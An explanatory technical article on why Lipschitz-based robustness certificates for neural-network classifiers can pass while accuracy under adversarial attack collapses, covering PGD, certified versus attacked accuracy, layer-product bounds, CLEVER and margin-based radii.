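# Why robustness certificates can pass while accuracy collapses under attack

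## Certificates, attacks and the accuracies they bear on

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about how a machine-learning classifier behaves when its input changes by a bounded amount. Researchers began seeking such proofs after two groups found, in the early 2010s, that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it, even when a person sees no difference. In the years that followed, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), researchers repeatedly proposed defences and showed that they withstood the known attacks, but then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weakened them. A proof should break this pattern because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

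A classifier can have a valid certificate and still get most attacked inputs wrong. The certificate and the failure then concern different things, and we need a few terms to say what they are.

### Scores, budgets and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph or a stretch of brain signal stored as a long list of values, and gives each class a score, also called a logit. The scores are written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. As the input changes, the scores usually change smoothly, but the prediction stays the same until another class has the highest score.

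Measuring a change to the input requires a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For a given norm and perturbation budget ε, the perturbation set is the norm ball around x, meaning every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that for an input of just two values, the ball is a diamond under ℓ1, a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. Photographs have many thousands of values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

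An adversarial example is an x′ inside the ball for which the classifier's output F(x′) differs from y, the true label of x. This definition relies on y also being the correct label for x′, which is reasonable for small budgets and less so for large ones.

To find an adversarial example, an attacker searches. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as roughly the strongest attack open to anyone working from gradients alone. Each round has three steps:

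1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label, so the gradient shows, for each input value, which direction does harm.
2. Move the input a short way in the harmful direction. Under ℓ∞ this means shifting every value by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. If the result has left the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside.

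The attacker repeats this for a few dozen rounds, checks the prediction, and often starts again from another random point in the ball. (It counts as "descent" because the attacker goes downhill on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. That is decent evidence that more restarts would not have helped much, although, as they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients never lead to. An unsuccessful attack therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust at that input, whereas a successful one proves that it isn't, since anyone can feed x′ to the classifier and see the error.

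### What a certifier does

A certifier takes a classifier, an input and a budget, and either proves that the prediction stays the same for every perturbation within the budget or returns no answer. The certified radius at that input is the distance within which the certifier has proved the prediction constant.

A certifier is sound if it certifies only predictions that no perturbation in the ball can change, and complete if it certifies all such predictions. Li and colleagues describe soundness as having no false positives and completeness as having no false negatives. For the common networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), complete certification is an NP-complete problem, and the running time of the known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most practical certifiers are therefore sound but incomplete.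 When one of them fails to certify a prediction, some perturbation in the ball may change it, or the method may be too loose to prove that none can.

The methods come in three main families.

A Lipschitz bound L means that a network's scores can move at most L times as far as its input does. A large enough margin between the top two scores therefore guarantees that the prediction holds within a given radius of the input. If L is known in advance, checking this takes only one run of the network.

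Verification treats the network and the perturbation ball as a system of constraints. An exact verifier uses a solver to find a point in the ball that changes the class or prove that there is none. A relaxed verifier replaces the true set of reachable scores with a larger set that is easier to compute. Interval bound propagation, the crudest relaxation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer. Modern tools tend to use relaxation to speed up an exact search.

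Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an old one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the old (base) classifier on each copy, and outputs the majority vote. If the winning class has probability at least p_A under the noise, Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% gives 0, about 84% gives 1, and about 97.7% gives 2. With σ = 0.5, an 84% vote gives a radius of 0.5, a 97.7% vote gives 1.0, and a bare majority gives a radius near 0. Shifting the input by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rival class lies behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The winner's share then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches one half exactly when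 ‖δ‖ equals the radius above. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the vote harder to win.

The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, which is why smoothing works on very large networks, but it also means that nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to set a lower bound on its share, abstaining when that bound did not exceed one half. This procedure gave each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The formula also treats all rival classes as one. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that a version that tracks the runner-up separately, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), can certify a radius even when the winner has less than half the vote.

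### Four accuracies and their order

All of this concerns one input at a time. Over a labelled test set, there are four different shares to keep apart.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right.
- Attacked accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a particular attack within the budget.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget.
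- Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε.

Robust accuracy is the accuracy people want to know, but usually nobody can compute it. The term can mislead because much of the literature uses it for the result of an attack. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of the full test set that remains correctly classified under attacks, which is attacked accuracy in the terms above.

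For one model, one test set, one norm and one budget, and a sound certifier,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

If the classifier is right on an input and a sound certificate guarantees the same prediction throughout the ball, then the classifier is right under every perturbation in the ball. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy therefore also counts towards robust accuracy. Every input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards attacked accuracy, because the attack's perturbation is one of those in the ball.

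Ten made-up test inputs show how the four come apart:

| Inputs | Clean prediction | Can a perturbation in the ball change it? | Result of the attack | Certificate at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | no | still right | yes |
| 5 | right | no | still right | no (method too loose) |
| 6 | right | yes | still right (search missed it) | no |
| 7, 8 | right | yes | wrong | no |
| 9 | wrong | no | still wrong | yes |
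| 10 | wrong | yes | still wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%, attacked accuracy 60%, robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 40%. Certified accuracy is lower than robust accuracy because input 5 is robust but has no certificate. Robust accuracy is lower than attacked accuracy because input 6 survives the attack but isn't robust. Input 9 has a valid certificate for a wrong answer, so the certifier issued five certificates, but only four count towards certified accuracy. With enough inputs like number 9, the share of inputs with certificates could exceed even the clean accuracy.

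The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy varies from network to network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results for networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, one network had 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack (a strong standard attack) and 65.20% certified accuracy. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures, which are about three points apart. At 8/255, the corresponding figures for a second network were 53.49%, 36.46% and 35.60%, with the last two less than one point apart.

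A "teacher" network trained against attacks but not for certification had a higher attacked accuracy at 2/255, 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten inputs within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten inputs is a small sample, and a timeout doesn't show that an attack on the input exists. The results show only that the teacher's robust accuracy lies between 0 and 72.41%, so it may well be the more robust network. Low certified accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of fragility than high certified accuracy is of robustness.

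The conditions for this ordering are easy to break without noticing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified and attack-based figures for a network-intrusion detector and finds the attack-based figure higher in every row, as it should be. But the attack-based figure covers only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs. A classifier that is right on 60 of 100 inputs and loses 6 of them to an attack has an attacked accuracy of 54% over all inputs, but 90% over the inputs it originally got right. The attack also uses the ℓ∞ norm while the certificate uses ℓ2, with the same number for both budgets. On an input of 100 values, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows changes of ℓ2 size up to 10ε. The paper acknowledges both problems and treats the comparison as a consistency check.

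With smoothing, each certificate also has a small probability of being wrong. At 0.1% per input, the effect on a test-set average is negligible.

### From "the certificate passes" to "the system works"

The ordering is also a useful diagnostic. If a model has a reported certified accuracy of 60%, an attack at the same budget and in the same norm cannot reduce its accuracy to 30%, provided the certifier is sound and counts only correct predictions. When such figures are reported, either the certifier is broken, the two figures are not comparable, or what passed was something other than certified accuracy. The last explanation is the usual one, and it applies to *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), where a certificate-style check on a decoder of brain signals passed for all nine subjects while PGD lowered the decoder's accuracy by 25.7 points.

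To get from a passing certificate to a system that does its job under attack, one needs six premises.

1. The proof concerns the decision and not only the scores. A limit on how far the scores can move tells nobody whether the top class changes until somebody compares that limit with the margin.

2. The certified prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class, with the same 75% vote, for every possible input. It earns a certificate everywhere and is nearly useless.

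3. The input that received the certificate is clean, or an attacker moved it by less than the radius. In a test the evaluator holds the original. A deployed system sees only what arrives, and Cullen and colleagues point out that an input which an attacker has already altered can earn a certificate too. If the original lies within the certified radius of the altered input, both get the same prediction and no harm follows. Otherwise the certificate may be protecting the attacker's answer.

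4. The perturbation set covers what happens and holds one true label. Rotating a photograph slightly can change a great many pixels by a lot, which puts the result outside any small norm ball. Enlarging the ball creates the opposite trouble, since a big enough ball around a handwritten 3 contains some perfectly good 8s, and a prediction that stays constant across all of them is wrong about some.

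5. The certified function is the one that runs. Proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, and computers round. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, state outright that their certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic and not to a deployed version in 32-bit precision. The difference can matter: Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that respond to details such as the order of floating-point operations, and with them misled every verifier they tested.

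6. The certified property is the one on which harm depends. An accuracy counts every mistake equally, while the people relying on the system may care about a few inputs, or a few kinds of error, far more than the rest. Jung and Szyller observe that a figure such as 90% under attack reveals nothing about which inputs are the easiest to attack.

Premises 1 to 3 hold for every input counted towards certified accuracy on a clean, labelled test set, because the decision on each is fixed and matches the true label, and nobody has tampered with the original input. Premises 4 to 6 depend on where and how the system runs, so no test-set figure can establish them. Checking only that the scores move no further than L times ε does not establish even premise 1.

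## What a bound on output sensitivity proves

The output-sensitivity check rests on one inequality. A network that turns inputs into scores is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

The smallest L that works is the network's Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is a valid bound too. If x′ lies in the ball of radius ε around x, then ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, and so

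‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lε.

From here on, both norms are ℓ2 unless stated otherwise, so the left side measures how far the whole list of scores has moved.

A classifier's predicted class can't satisfy such an inequality unless it is the same for every input, as Brau and colleagues observe. A Lipschitz function is continuous, whereas a predicted class changes in jumps. The inequality also doesn't include the true label.

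A finite L also doesn't set a network apart. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network has one if it is built from standard layers other than attention layers (the core component of language models). Training leaves the value of L unknown, and computing it exactly is NP-hard, so people compute an upper bound.

### Multiplying the layers

The usual upper bound goes back to one of the papers that first described adversarial examples, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. It works one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU. If two inputs to the layer differ by r, the constant cancels and the difference becomes Wr. Its length is at most ‖W‖‖r‖, where the operator norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. ReLU never pushes two numbers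 further apart, so ‖W‖ is a Lipschitz bound for the layer. The next layer receives inputs at most ‖W₁‖‖r‖ apart and stretches that distance by at most ‖W₂‖. Continuing to the last layer K gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) extended the method to other common parts of a network. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the bound on the result is the sum of the branches' bounds. Batch normalization multiplies each value by a factor that is fixed once training ends, so its bound is the largest of those factors.

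Szegedy and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer method to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. From input to output, the layer bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their running product is 27.5 after two layers, about 1,444 after four, about 15,900 after five and 792,792 after all eight, or roughly 793,000. (AlexNet's normalization layers, which the list leaves out, would contribute factors of their own.)

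Pixel values in these experiments ran from 0 to 1, so one brightness step in one colour of one pixel is a change of 1/255. With L = 793,000, the inequality allows that step to move the scores by up to about 3,100. The gaps between an image classifier's scores are usually in single or double digits. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that the smallest possible change to a photograph could give any class the highest score.

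That doesn't mean AlexNet behaves this way. Szegedy and colleagues warned that they had computed upper bounds, and that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. They added that small bounds guarantee that none can appear, but this is right only if the bounds are small compared with the gaps between the scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that a scaling layer at the end of a network changes its Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction. Dividing all of AlexNet's scores by 793,000, for example, would reduce the bound to 1 without removing any adversarial examples.

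### Why the product overstates

Multiplying the layers' operator norms assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. This can be far from true, as two layers acting on two values show. The first layer is diag(10, 0.1), which multiplies the first value by 10 and the second by 0.1. The second is diag(0.1, 10), which does the reverse. Each has an operator norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. Together they leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and it is still 1 with a ReLU between them. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of 10²⁰ and a true constant of 1.

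The gap is less extreme in trained networks, but still large. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) reports a product of 2,510 for the five convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. It also reports the steepest slope at each of 500 photographs, the largest of which was 1.44. Since 500 photographs may miss the steepest place, the true constant lies somewhere between 1.44 and 2,510.

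Zou and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, the direction that a layer stretches most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce, as in the example above. Second, ReLU and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) tend to pull points together, and the product does not account for this. The researchers removed the ReLUs to gauge their effect and compared random pairs of photographs. The largest ratio of output change to input change rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet. In GoogleNet, a deeper network with a product bound of about 10¹³, it rose from 0.048 to 1,100.

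*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) recounts a calculation by Virmaux and Scaman of how fast the misalignment accumulates. If the layers' most-stretched directions are independent and random, each junction between layers reduces the bound by a factor of about π. AlexNet's eight layers have seven junctions, and π⁷ is about 3,000, so the bound would fall from 793,000 to about 260. Luo and colleagues caution that the directions are not independent in real networks, so this figure is a guide to the size of the effect and not a bound.

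Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each approximation loses on the way from a computed bound to an actual attack. A margin divided by L gives, up to a constant, a radius within which the prediction is safe. Replacing the computed L with the true global constant would enlarge that radius, and replacing the global constant with the local one, the steepest slope near the input in question, would enlarge it again. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is larger still. For a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, the estimated factors were:

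| Step | Ordinary training | Trained for a large margin relative to L |
|---|---|---|
| From the computed bound to the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From the global to the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From the local constant to the smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the factors multiply to about 82. This agrees with the paper's other figures, since the median size of the perturbations that fooled the network was 0.97, about 81 times the median guaranteed radius of 0.012. Nearly all of the loss came from multiplying the layers.

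The separate factors are only estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the local constant as the largest gradient at 100 randomly perturbed copies of the input, and the global constant as the largest of the local ones. Both estimates may be too low, which would make the factor of 39.9 too high. They cancel in the overall figure, which depends only on the bound and the attack. These results describe one small network in 2018, before most of the tighter methods below existed. The right-hand column remains more relevant because it shows that the looseness depends partly on training. When the same architecture was trained to account for the bound, the total looseness was a factor of only about 1.7.

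### A check that every network passes

Suppose an evaluator computes a valid L, runs an attack with budget ε, and compares how far the scores moved with Lε. The movement cannot exceed Lε, because the bound holds for every pair of inputs, including the original input and the attacked one. Bindra ran this kind of check on the brain-signal decoder.

The check cannot distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, because both are certain to pass. A network with random, untrained weights passes, and so does one that PGD reduces to 0% accuracy. AlexNet passes on the images that Szegedy and colleagues built to fool it. Those images differed from the originals by about 0.0065 per pixel value (root mean square), which is an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At that distance, the bound allows the scores to change by 2 million. Raising the budget doesn't make the check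 harder, because the limit rises in proportion to ε.

If the scores move by more than Lε, then L was not an upper bound, or someone measured the perturbation or the scores in the wrong norm. So the check tests the arithmetic, not the model. It is still useful, because L can be wrong for several reasons besides rounding error.

The usual way to compute an operator norm is power iteration, which starts with a random vector and applies the layer and its transpose repeatedly until the stretching factor settles. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a number that is too small. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a correction that turns the unfinished result into an upper bound that holds with a known probability. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance of failure is below one in a trillion. They also criticize an earlier design, Parseval networks, for ignoring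 its batch-normalization layers, which left the Lipschitz constant of the whole network uncontrolled.

A published theorem can be wrong. *LipSDP*, a 2019 method for computing tighter bounds, originally included a version with fewer restrictions on one of its matrices, but other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) therefore requires that matrix to be diagonal.

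The check is a weak way to catch such mistakes, though, because a loose bound can be miscalculated by a large factor and still pass. In the two-layer example, a programmer who forgot the second layer would report L = 10 instead of 100, and every perturbation would still pass because the true constant is 1. If Zou and colleagues had understated their AlexNet bound by a factor of 1,000, they would have got 2.51, still above every slope they measured.

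The observed change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation is a lower limit on the true constant. This ratio is worth reporting beside L because it shows how loose L might be.

### Tighter bounds

Better methods improve on the product by accounting for how the layers interact and by restricting the bound to the relevant part of the input space.

*LipSDP* does the former. The product bound uses only the fact that an activation function never increases distances. With ReLU, a neuron's output also never falls when its input rises. Together, these facts mean that v(u − v) ≥ 0, where u is the change in a neuron's input and v is the change in its output. *LipSDP* writes down one such inequality for every neuron, gives each a non-negative weight, and adds them up. It then searches for the weights that prove the smallest limit on the change in the scores. The search is a semidefinite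 program, a kind of optimization in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and solvers can handle it in polynomial time.

On the two-layer example with a ReLU in between, this program finds the true constant of 1 by giving the two neurons weights of 0.01 and 100. A variant that needs less computation uses a single weight for each layer, and the best bound it can prove here is about 50. That is half the product bound but 50 times the true constant, so much of the gain comes from weighting neurons individually.

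Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that the product bound is one feasible solution of the *LipSDP* program, so the program's best solution is never worse than the product bound. Finding that best solution takes a lot of computation because the program's matrix has a row for every neuron in the network. Syed and Hu therefore look for good solutions that an explicit formula can give without a solver. On three-layer networks trained to read handwritten digits, they lowered the bounds of the best earlier formula from 18.79 to 17.32 with 100 neurons per layer, and from 19.92 to 18.92 with 400. For a random network of 100 layers, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The new bounds are 5 to 9% lower and take about the same amount of computation.

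An even simpler improvement works for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. In *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Pintore and Després (2024) replace every weight with its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the norm once at the end. They prove that the result is never larger than the product of the separate norms, and on the two-layer example it is 1. They call the product of norms the "worst bound", and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound".

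Looking at a limited region helps because a network is rarely at its steepest near the input in question. Within a small ball, many ReLU units receive only positive inputs and so have a slope of exactly 1, and many others receive only negative inputs and have a slope of 0. Only the rest remain uncertain. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine this with the semidefinite approach. Their method works through the network as follows:

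1. Bound the range of inputs that each neuron in the layer can receive, given the ball around x.
2. Use that range to narrow the limits on the neuron's slope.
3. Solve a small optimization problem for the layer and pass a summary matrix on to the next one.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the result is a proven upper bound for the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 neurons in each. Ordinary *LipSDP* could not finish these within an hour unless they split each network into ten-layer pieces and multiplied the results, which brings back some of the looseness. One competing method returned estimates above the plain product. As they shrank the ball, their bound approached the exact slope at its centre, so it could hardly be tightened further for very small balls.

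These networks are small by current standards, and the large random ones took only five input values. Other methods make different trade-offs between exactness and network size. Luo and colleagues describe *LipMIP*, which uses integer programming to find the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region but needs much more computation. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), a 2022 method that combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound (splitting a hard problem into cases and bounding each) gives nearly exact bounds on somewhat larger models. For very large networks, Syed and Hu still consider scaling *LipSDP* an open problem, and the product remains the most popular choice.

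A tighter or local bound does not fix the output-sensitivity check. Every network would still pass if L were exactly the true constant, and with a local bound every network passes for all perturbations inside the region the bound covers. A tighter L is useful when comparing Lε with the margin, because the comparison can then certify predictions that it could not with a looser L.

### Sampled estimates

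An alternative to these computations is to measure the slope at many points. The best-known method is the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). For an input x₀, let g be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. CLEVER draws several batches of random points from a ball around x₀, computes the size of the gradient of g at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with a definite upper end, to these maxima and uses that upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is g(x₀) divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the ball, and it estimates the distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial example.

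The method is fast and works on large networks, but Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Each sampled gradient gives only a lower limit on the local constant, and the fitted curve extrapolates from these to a maximum that nobody has observed.

His counterexample is a fragile network with an added first step that rounds every pixel value to one of the 256 standard brightness levels. The rounding barely changes the network's behavior, and adversarial examples still work. But the combined function is now flat except at jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. CLEVER therefore measures gradients of zero, as it would for a constant function, and gives the network a high robustness score. This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful for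 finding attacks, and it makes gradient-based attacks fail too.

A staircase function isn't Lipschitz, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that are. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, which grows as the ramps get narrower, while the chance of sampling a point on a ramp shrinks. For any fixed number of samples, the ramps can be made narrow enough for the samples to miss. He added that similar failures can occur by accident, such as when a sigmoid unit saturates and the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when they do.

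*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER computes gradients from the logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that sampling many points makes it likely that some fall outside a masked region. The paper also extended the method to networks with a non-differentiable step such as rounding. These are sensible repairs for known kinds of masking, but sampling offers no guarantee and can still miss the narrow ramps. Eight years later, Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but say it provides no formal certificate.

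Sampling can miss steep places even without masking. Zou and colleagues compared a million random pairs of photographs, and the largest ratio they found for AlexNet was 0.0073. When they followed the worst direction at a single image, they found a slope of 1.44, about 200 times larger. The slope in that direction is steep only very close to the image, and two different photographs are never that close.

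If an evaluator used 0.0073 as L, the output-sensitivity check could fail, because a tiny step in the worst direction would move the scores much further than that value allows. This would show only that the estimate was too low. If the check passed, the attack would merely have failed to expose the error, and the evaluator would no longer have a theorem covering the perturbations that nobody tried.

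## From score movement to decisions: the margin

The quantity missing from the output-sensitivity check is the margin, the lead of the winning class over its closest rival:

M(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x),

where y is the predicted class and the maximum runs over all the others. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved in 2018 how large the margin has to be to guarantee the prediction, and the proof is short.

### From a bound to a radius

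Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and let d = f(x′) − f(x) be the vector of score changes. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of d to at most Lε. The lead of class y over a rival class j changes by d_y − d_j.

The attacker does the most damage by lowering the score of y and raising the score of j by the same amount a, with every other score left alone. The list d then has length √(a² + a²) = √2a, so a can be at most Lε/√2, and the lead shrinks by 2a = √2Lε. No other split does worse, because (d_y − d_j)² is never more than 2(d_y² + d_j²). (The difference between the two is (d_y + d_j)², which cannot be negative.)

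Every rival starts at least M(x) behind, so none can catch up as long as √2Lε is less than M(x). The prediction therefore holds for every perturbation smaller than

r(x) = M(x) / (√2L).

At exactly this distance, the worst possible outcome is a tie. Brau and colleagues give versions for other norms. Under ℓ∞ the √2 becomes 2, because both scores can move by Lε at once. Under ℓ1 it becomes 1, because the movements of the two scores can total at most Lε.

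A network that gives two classes the scores 3 and 1 has a margin of 2. If L = 1, the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If L = 100, it is about 0.0141. Researchers usually test this kind of certificate on images at a budget of 36/255, or about 0.141. The same scores therefore give a radius ten times the usual budget when L = 1 and a tenth of it when L = 100.

### One classifier, two checks

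A classifier with one input value shows how the output-sensitivity check and the margin certificate can give different results. Its scores are (kx, −kx) for some positive k, so it predicts the first class when x is positive and the second when it is negative. The test set has two inputs, x = 0.1 from the first class and x = −0.1 from the second, so clean accuracy is 100%.

Shifting x by δ changes the scores by (kδ, −kδ), a vector of length √2·k|δ|. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly L = √2·k, because every pair of inputs attains it.

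Let the budget be 0.25. The output-sensitivity check then allows the scores to move by up to √2k × 0.25, or about 0.354k. An attacker shifts the input 0.1 to −0.15, which changes the scores from (0.1k, −0.1k) to (−0.15k, 0.15k). This is a movement of about 0.354k, so the check passes. An attacker can likewise shift the input −0.1 to 0.15. Both predictions are now wrong, and accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%.

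For the margin certificate, the lead at x = 0.1 is 0.2k, which gives a radius of

0.2k / (√2 × √2k) = 0.1.

That equals the distance to the decision boundary at 0. A radius of 0.25 would need a lead of 0.5k, so the certifier correctly gives no certificate at that radius.

L is tight here, so a loose bound doesn't explain the first result. The check passes because it doesn't depend on the lead.

The example doesn't depend on the attacker's budget being large enough to make the two inputs identical. They are only 0.2 apart, so the attacker can move both to 0, where no classifier can be right about both. But if each input also had a second value, 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and this classifier ignored it, every figure above would stay the same. A different classifier that used the second value could withstand any perturbation smaller than 1.

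### Rescaling the scores

The constant k has dropped out of the radius. With the same inputs and the same budget of 0.25:

| k | L | Largest score movement | Margin | Certified radius | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0141 | 0.00354 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.354 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 100 | 141 | 35.4 | 20 | 0.1 | 0% |

The choice of k never changes a decision, but a developer who wanted to report stable outputs could set k = 0.01 and truthfully state that no attack within the budget moves the scores by more than 0.004.

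Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by a constant T so that the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this divides both the margin and L by T and leaves the certified radius unchanged. The radius stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the margin to L.

A large margin is therefore no more informative by itself than a small L. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of about 0.24. The second network's margin is thirty times smaller, but its safe distance is more than three times larger. Even an exact calculation of L would not have helped the ResNet, because its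 scores must have a true Lipschitz constant of at least about 100 to lose a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07.

### What a loose bound does, and what a refusal means

Overestimating L makes the output-sensitivity check easier to pass, because the permitted movement Lε grows with L, but it makes the margin certificate harder to obtain, because L is in the denominator of the radius. For AlexNet, where the bound on L is 793,000, a generous margin of 10 gives a radius of about 0.000009, roughly 440 times smaller than one brightness step in one colour of one pixel. Similarly, the margin test certified none of the inputs to Bindra's brain-signal decoders.

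So a loose L makes the first check vacuous and leads the second to refuse, that is, to give no certificate. The second error is the safer one, since it costs certificates and never issues a false one. (An L that is too small is the dangerous case for the margin certificate, because it inflates the radius.)

A refusal means only that M(x) is no larger than √2Lε for the computed bound L. If the network with scores 3 and 1 has a true constant of 1 but a computed bound of 100, the certifier refuses a budget of 0.1 even though the prediction is safe out to 1.41. An evaluator with a tight enough bound would certify the same prediction.

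Even with an exact L, the certificate can fail to certify a robust input. In the one-value example, the lead falls at the fastest possible rate all the way to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. In a larger network, the steepest slope may be far from the input, or in a direction that doesn't shrink the lead over the rival.

Suppose the last layer of a network computes two scores, 10u and 10u + v, from two values u and v. The lead between them depends only on v, so changing u can't change the decision. But the layer's Lipschitz constant L is about 14.2, almost entirely because of u. The formula with √2L therefore bounds the change in the lead at about 20 per unit of change in (u, v), although the lead actually changes by at most 1.

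Tsuzuku and colleagues give a second version of the certificate that removes this waste. For each rival j, it replaces √2L with the Lipschitz bound of everything before the last layer, multiplied by ‖w_y − w_j‖, the distance between the two classes' lists of weights in the last layer. Here that distance is 1, so the second version is twenty times better than the first. It also takes almost no computation, and they used it in their experiments.

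To find out whether a refused input is vulnerable, an evaluator has to attack it or run an exact verifier. If the attack fails and the verifier is too slow to finish, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the input is vulnerable.

### Building L = 1 into a network

A designer can fix L in advance instead of computing it for a finished network. The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound on L because the directions that the layers stretch most rarely line up. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another, and a product of orthogonal matrices has a norm of exactly 1. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore make the linear layers orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, and choose other parts that never increase distances. ReLU meets this condition but discards negative values, so these networks usually sort pairs of values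 or take absolute values instead, which preserves the length of the gradient.

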